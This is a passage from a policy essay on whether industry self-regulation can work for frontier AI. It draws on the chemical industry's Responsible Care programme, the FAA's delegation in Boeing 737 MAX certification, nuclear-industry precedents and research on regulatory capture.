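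The chemical industry also acted after a disaster, the 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands of people. By 1990, 14 per cent of Americans had a favourable opinion of the industry, down from 30 per cent ten years earlier. The main American trade association launched its Responsible Care programme in October 1989 and required all its members, about 180 companies, to join.

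The programme had six codes covering more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets. Each company assessed its own progress and its chief executive signed the result, but nobody outside the company had to check it. When King and Lenox studied the programme for *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the association had not expelled any company for falling short. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The government kept its environmental laws and still required plants to report their toxic emissions.

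King and Lenox used those reports to compare members with non-members. Their sample covered about 1,500 companies, according to Lenox's account in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, a common solvent. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and type of product, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below that prediction.

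The companies that joined polluted more than others of the same size and type. From 1990 to 1996, they improved no faster than non-members, and in some analyses they improved more slowly. King and Lenox warn against concluding that membership made companies worse, because the difference was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for fixed differences between companies. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully. The whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half during the study, so a report on members alone could have made the programme look successful.

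Responsible Care did help the industry financially. Before it began, an accident at one chemical company hurt the share prices of others. These losses became much smaller afterwards, according to *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, from the Tuck School of Business. King's research had found no improvement in members' performance from the programme, so an industry programme can reassure investors without improving safety.

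The contrast with INPO suggests that outside checks and the threat of government action matter, though two cases cannot prove it. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King lists both among the features of effective programmes, along with a forum for revising the rules.

### Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes the final decision on a new aircraft design. In that sense, Boeing cannot certify its own planes, as the journalist Sanger (2026) pointed out in an article on the White House accord. But the FAA has long delegated much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees. Since 2009, Boeing has had a special unit for this work, whose members act on the FAA's behalf while Boeing pays their salaries. The FAA can keep any part of the work for itself.

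The 737 MAX had new software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down automatically. In the original version, a false reading from a single sensor could trigger it. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, but the FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know the full extent of the change. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its employees had deceived those officials. The pilots' manuals did not explain the software.

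A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and killed 189 people. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It warned pilots but let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 157 people. The FAA grounded the plane three days later, after many other countries had, and kept it on the ground for 20 months. A U.S. House committee blamed mistakes and concealment at Boeing and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA.

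The FAA delegated work throughout some of the safest years in American air travel, so the crashes do not show that delegation always fails. Without it, the agency would have needed many more engineers. But the FAA's power to refuse a certificate did not protect the public when the agency did not understand what it was approving. An American AI agency with the power to block releases could make the same mistake, especially if a developer changed a model after the main tests.

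The FAA has since used more steps of the pyramid. In 2019 it took back Boeing's authority to approve individual 737 MAX planes for delivery, and returned part of it in 2025. After a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA limited production to 38 planes a month. Congress also passed a law in 2020 that gave the FAA more control over which company employees act on its behalf and barred companies from interfering with their work.

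### How an industry captures its regulator

Regulatory capture is when a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees rather than the public. It can happen without bribery, because officials who hear mostly from companies may gradually start to see problems as the companies do.

The conditions that help regulators and firms cooperate also make regulatory capture easier. In the study of 96 Australian agencies, the more cooperative ones tended to oversee a small number of firms in one industry, send the same inspectors back to the same companies, and hire people from the industry. An agency for frontier AI would probably do all three.

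Capture can come through a regulator's dependence on the industry for information, staff or money. Each kind of dependence already exists in AI.

| Dependence | How it can influence a regulator | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Companies choose what officials learn, as with MCAS | Developers commented on a federal testing framework that the public has not seen |
| Staff | Officials may hope for a job in the industry, or share the views of former colleagues there | An adviser to CAISI also sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation |
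| Money | A regulator may avoid offending those who provide its resources | Anthropic has offered government testers computing power and staff |

None of these examples proves that capture has happened. People with ties to the industry can still favour strict oversight. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 White House pledges, has since consulted for Anthropic and other firms, yet he told Sanger that the federal government would need to act again.

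Industries can also put pressure on a regulator through politicians. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes how nuclear enforcement grew after the accident, until a Republican Congress set out to weaken it in the 1990s. The campaign group Project on Government Oversight complained in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) that the NRC had left some "high priority" safety issues open for nearly 20 years. Those delays may have had other causes, but a regulator with opponents in Congress has a reason to avoid confronting the industry.

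Agencies often rotate inspectors or limit their discretion to prevent capture. Ayres and Braithwaite point out that frequent rotation gives inspectors and firms less chance to build cooperation, and that an inspector with no discretion cannot accept a better solution that the rule writers did not foresee. They prefer to give a public interest group the same information as the regulator, a seat in negotiations, and the right to sue if the regulator does nothing. Some Australian states have given elected union safety representatives many of these rights, but Ayres and Braithwaite describe their case for the idea as purely theoretical. In AI, such a group would need security clearance to see some of the evidence.

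Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods before people can move between AI companies and auditors, and standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. These precautions are sensible, but evidence on how well they work is limited. The Gujarat trial gives stronger support for changing how auditors are chosen and paid, but it involved private auditors, so it does not directly show how to keep a government agency independent.

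### How similar is AI?

| | Nuclear power | Chemicals | Large airliners | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of change | Slow, since reactors run for decades | Varies by product | Years between new designs | Months between leading models |
| Number of firms | 26 operators when the oil spill commission reported | About 180 members in the programme | Two dominant manufacturers | A handful of leading developers, with others close behind |
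| Shared interest in avoiding one firm's accident | Very strong | Strong, but mainly about reputation | Mixed, because a rival can gain orders | Mixed, for the same reason |
| Can outsiders measure failures? | Partly | Yes, for reported emissions | Crashes, but not hidden flaws | Poorly |

Nuclear power is the most encouraging precedent, but AI lacks some of the conditions that helped INPO. In INPO's early years, most power companies sold electricity in their own territories and had little to lose by helping one another, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission suggested that oil companies create something like INPO. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* warned that such a body would raise competition concerns and could expose trade secrets. Both problems also apply to AI.

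AI companies share some of the nuclear industry's interest in preventing one another's accidents. The summer's incidents led to investigations of several developers and increased support for strict laws that would affect them all. A catastrophe would probably do much more. But when one developer withdraws a model after a smaller failure, its rivals may gain customers, so they have less reason to help prevent such failures than nuclear operators had.

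INPO's closed rankings would be easy to copy in AI because there are few leading developers. A chief executive might be uncomfortable learning, in front of competitors, that their company's safeguards were the weakest. But INPO's inspection schedule would be far too slow. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September, so an inspector who came every 24 months would miss several generations of models.

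AI compares worst with the chemical industry on measurement. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care's claims because the law required plants to report their emissions, whether or not they belonged to the programme. AI has no comparable public record of incidents or failed safeguards. If the Standards Authority for Frontier AI turned out like Responsible Care, outsiders might not be able to tell. Before the new body starts work, governments could reduce that risk by requiring members and non-members to report incidents and test results in the same form.
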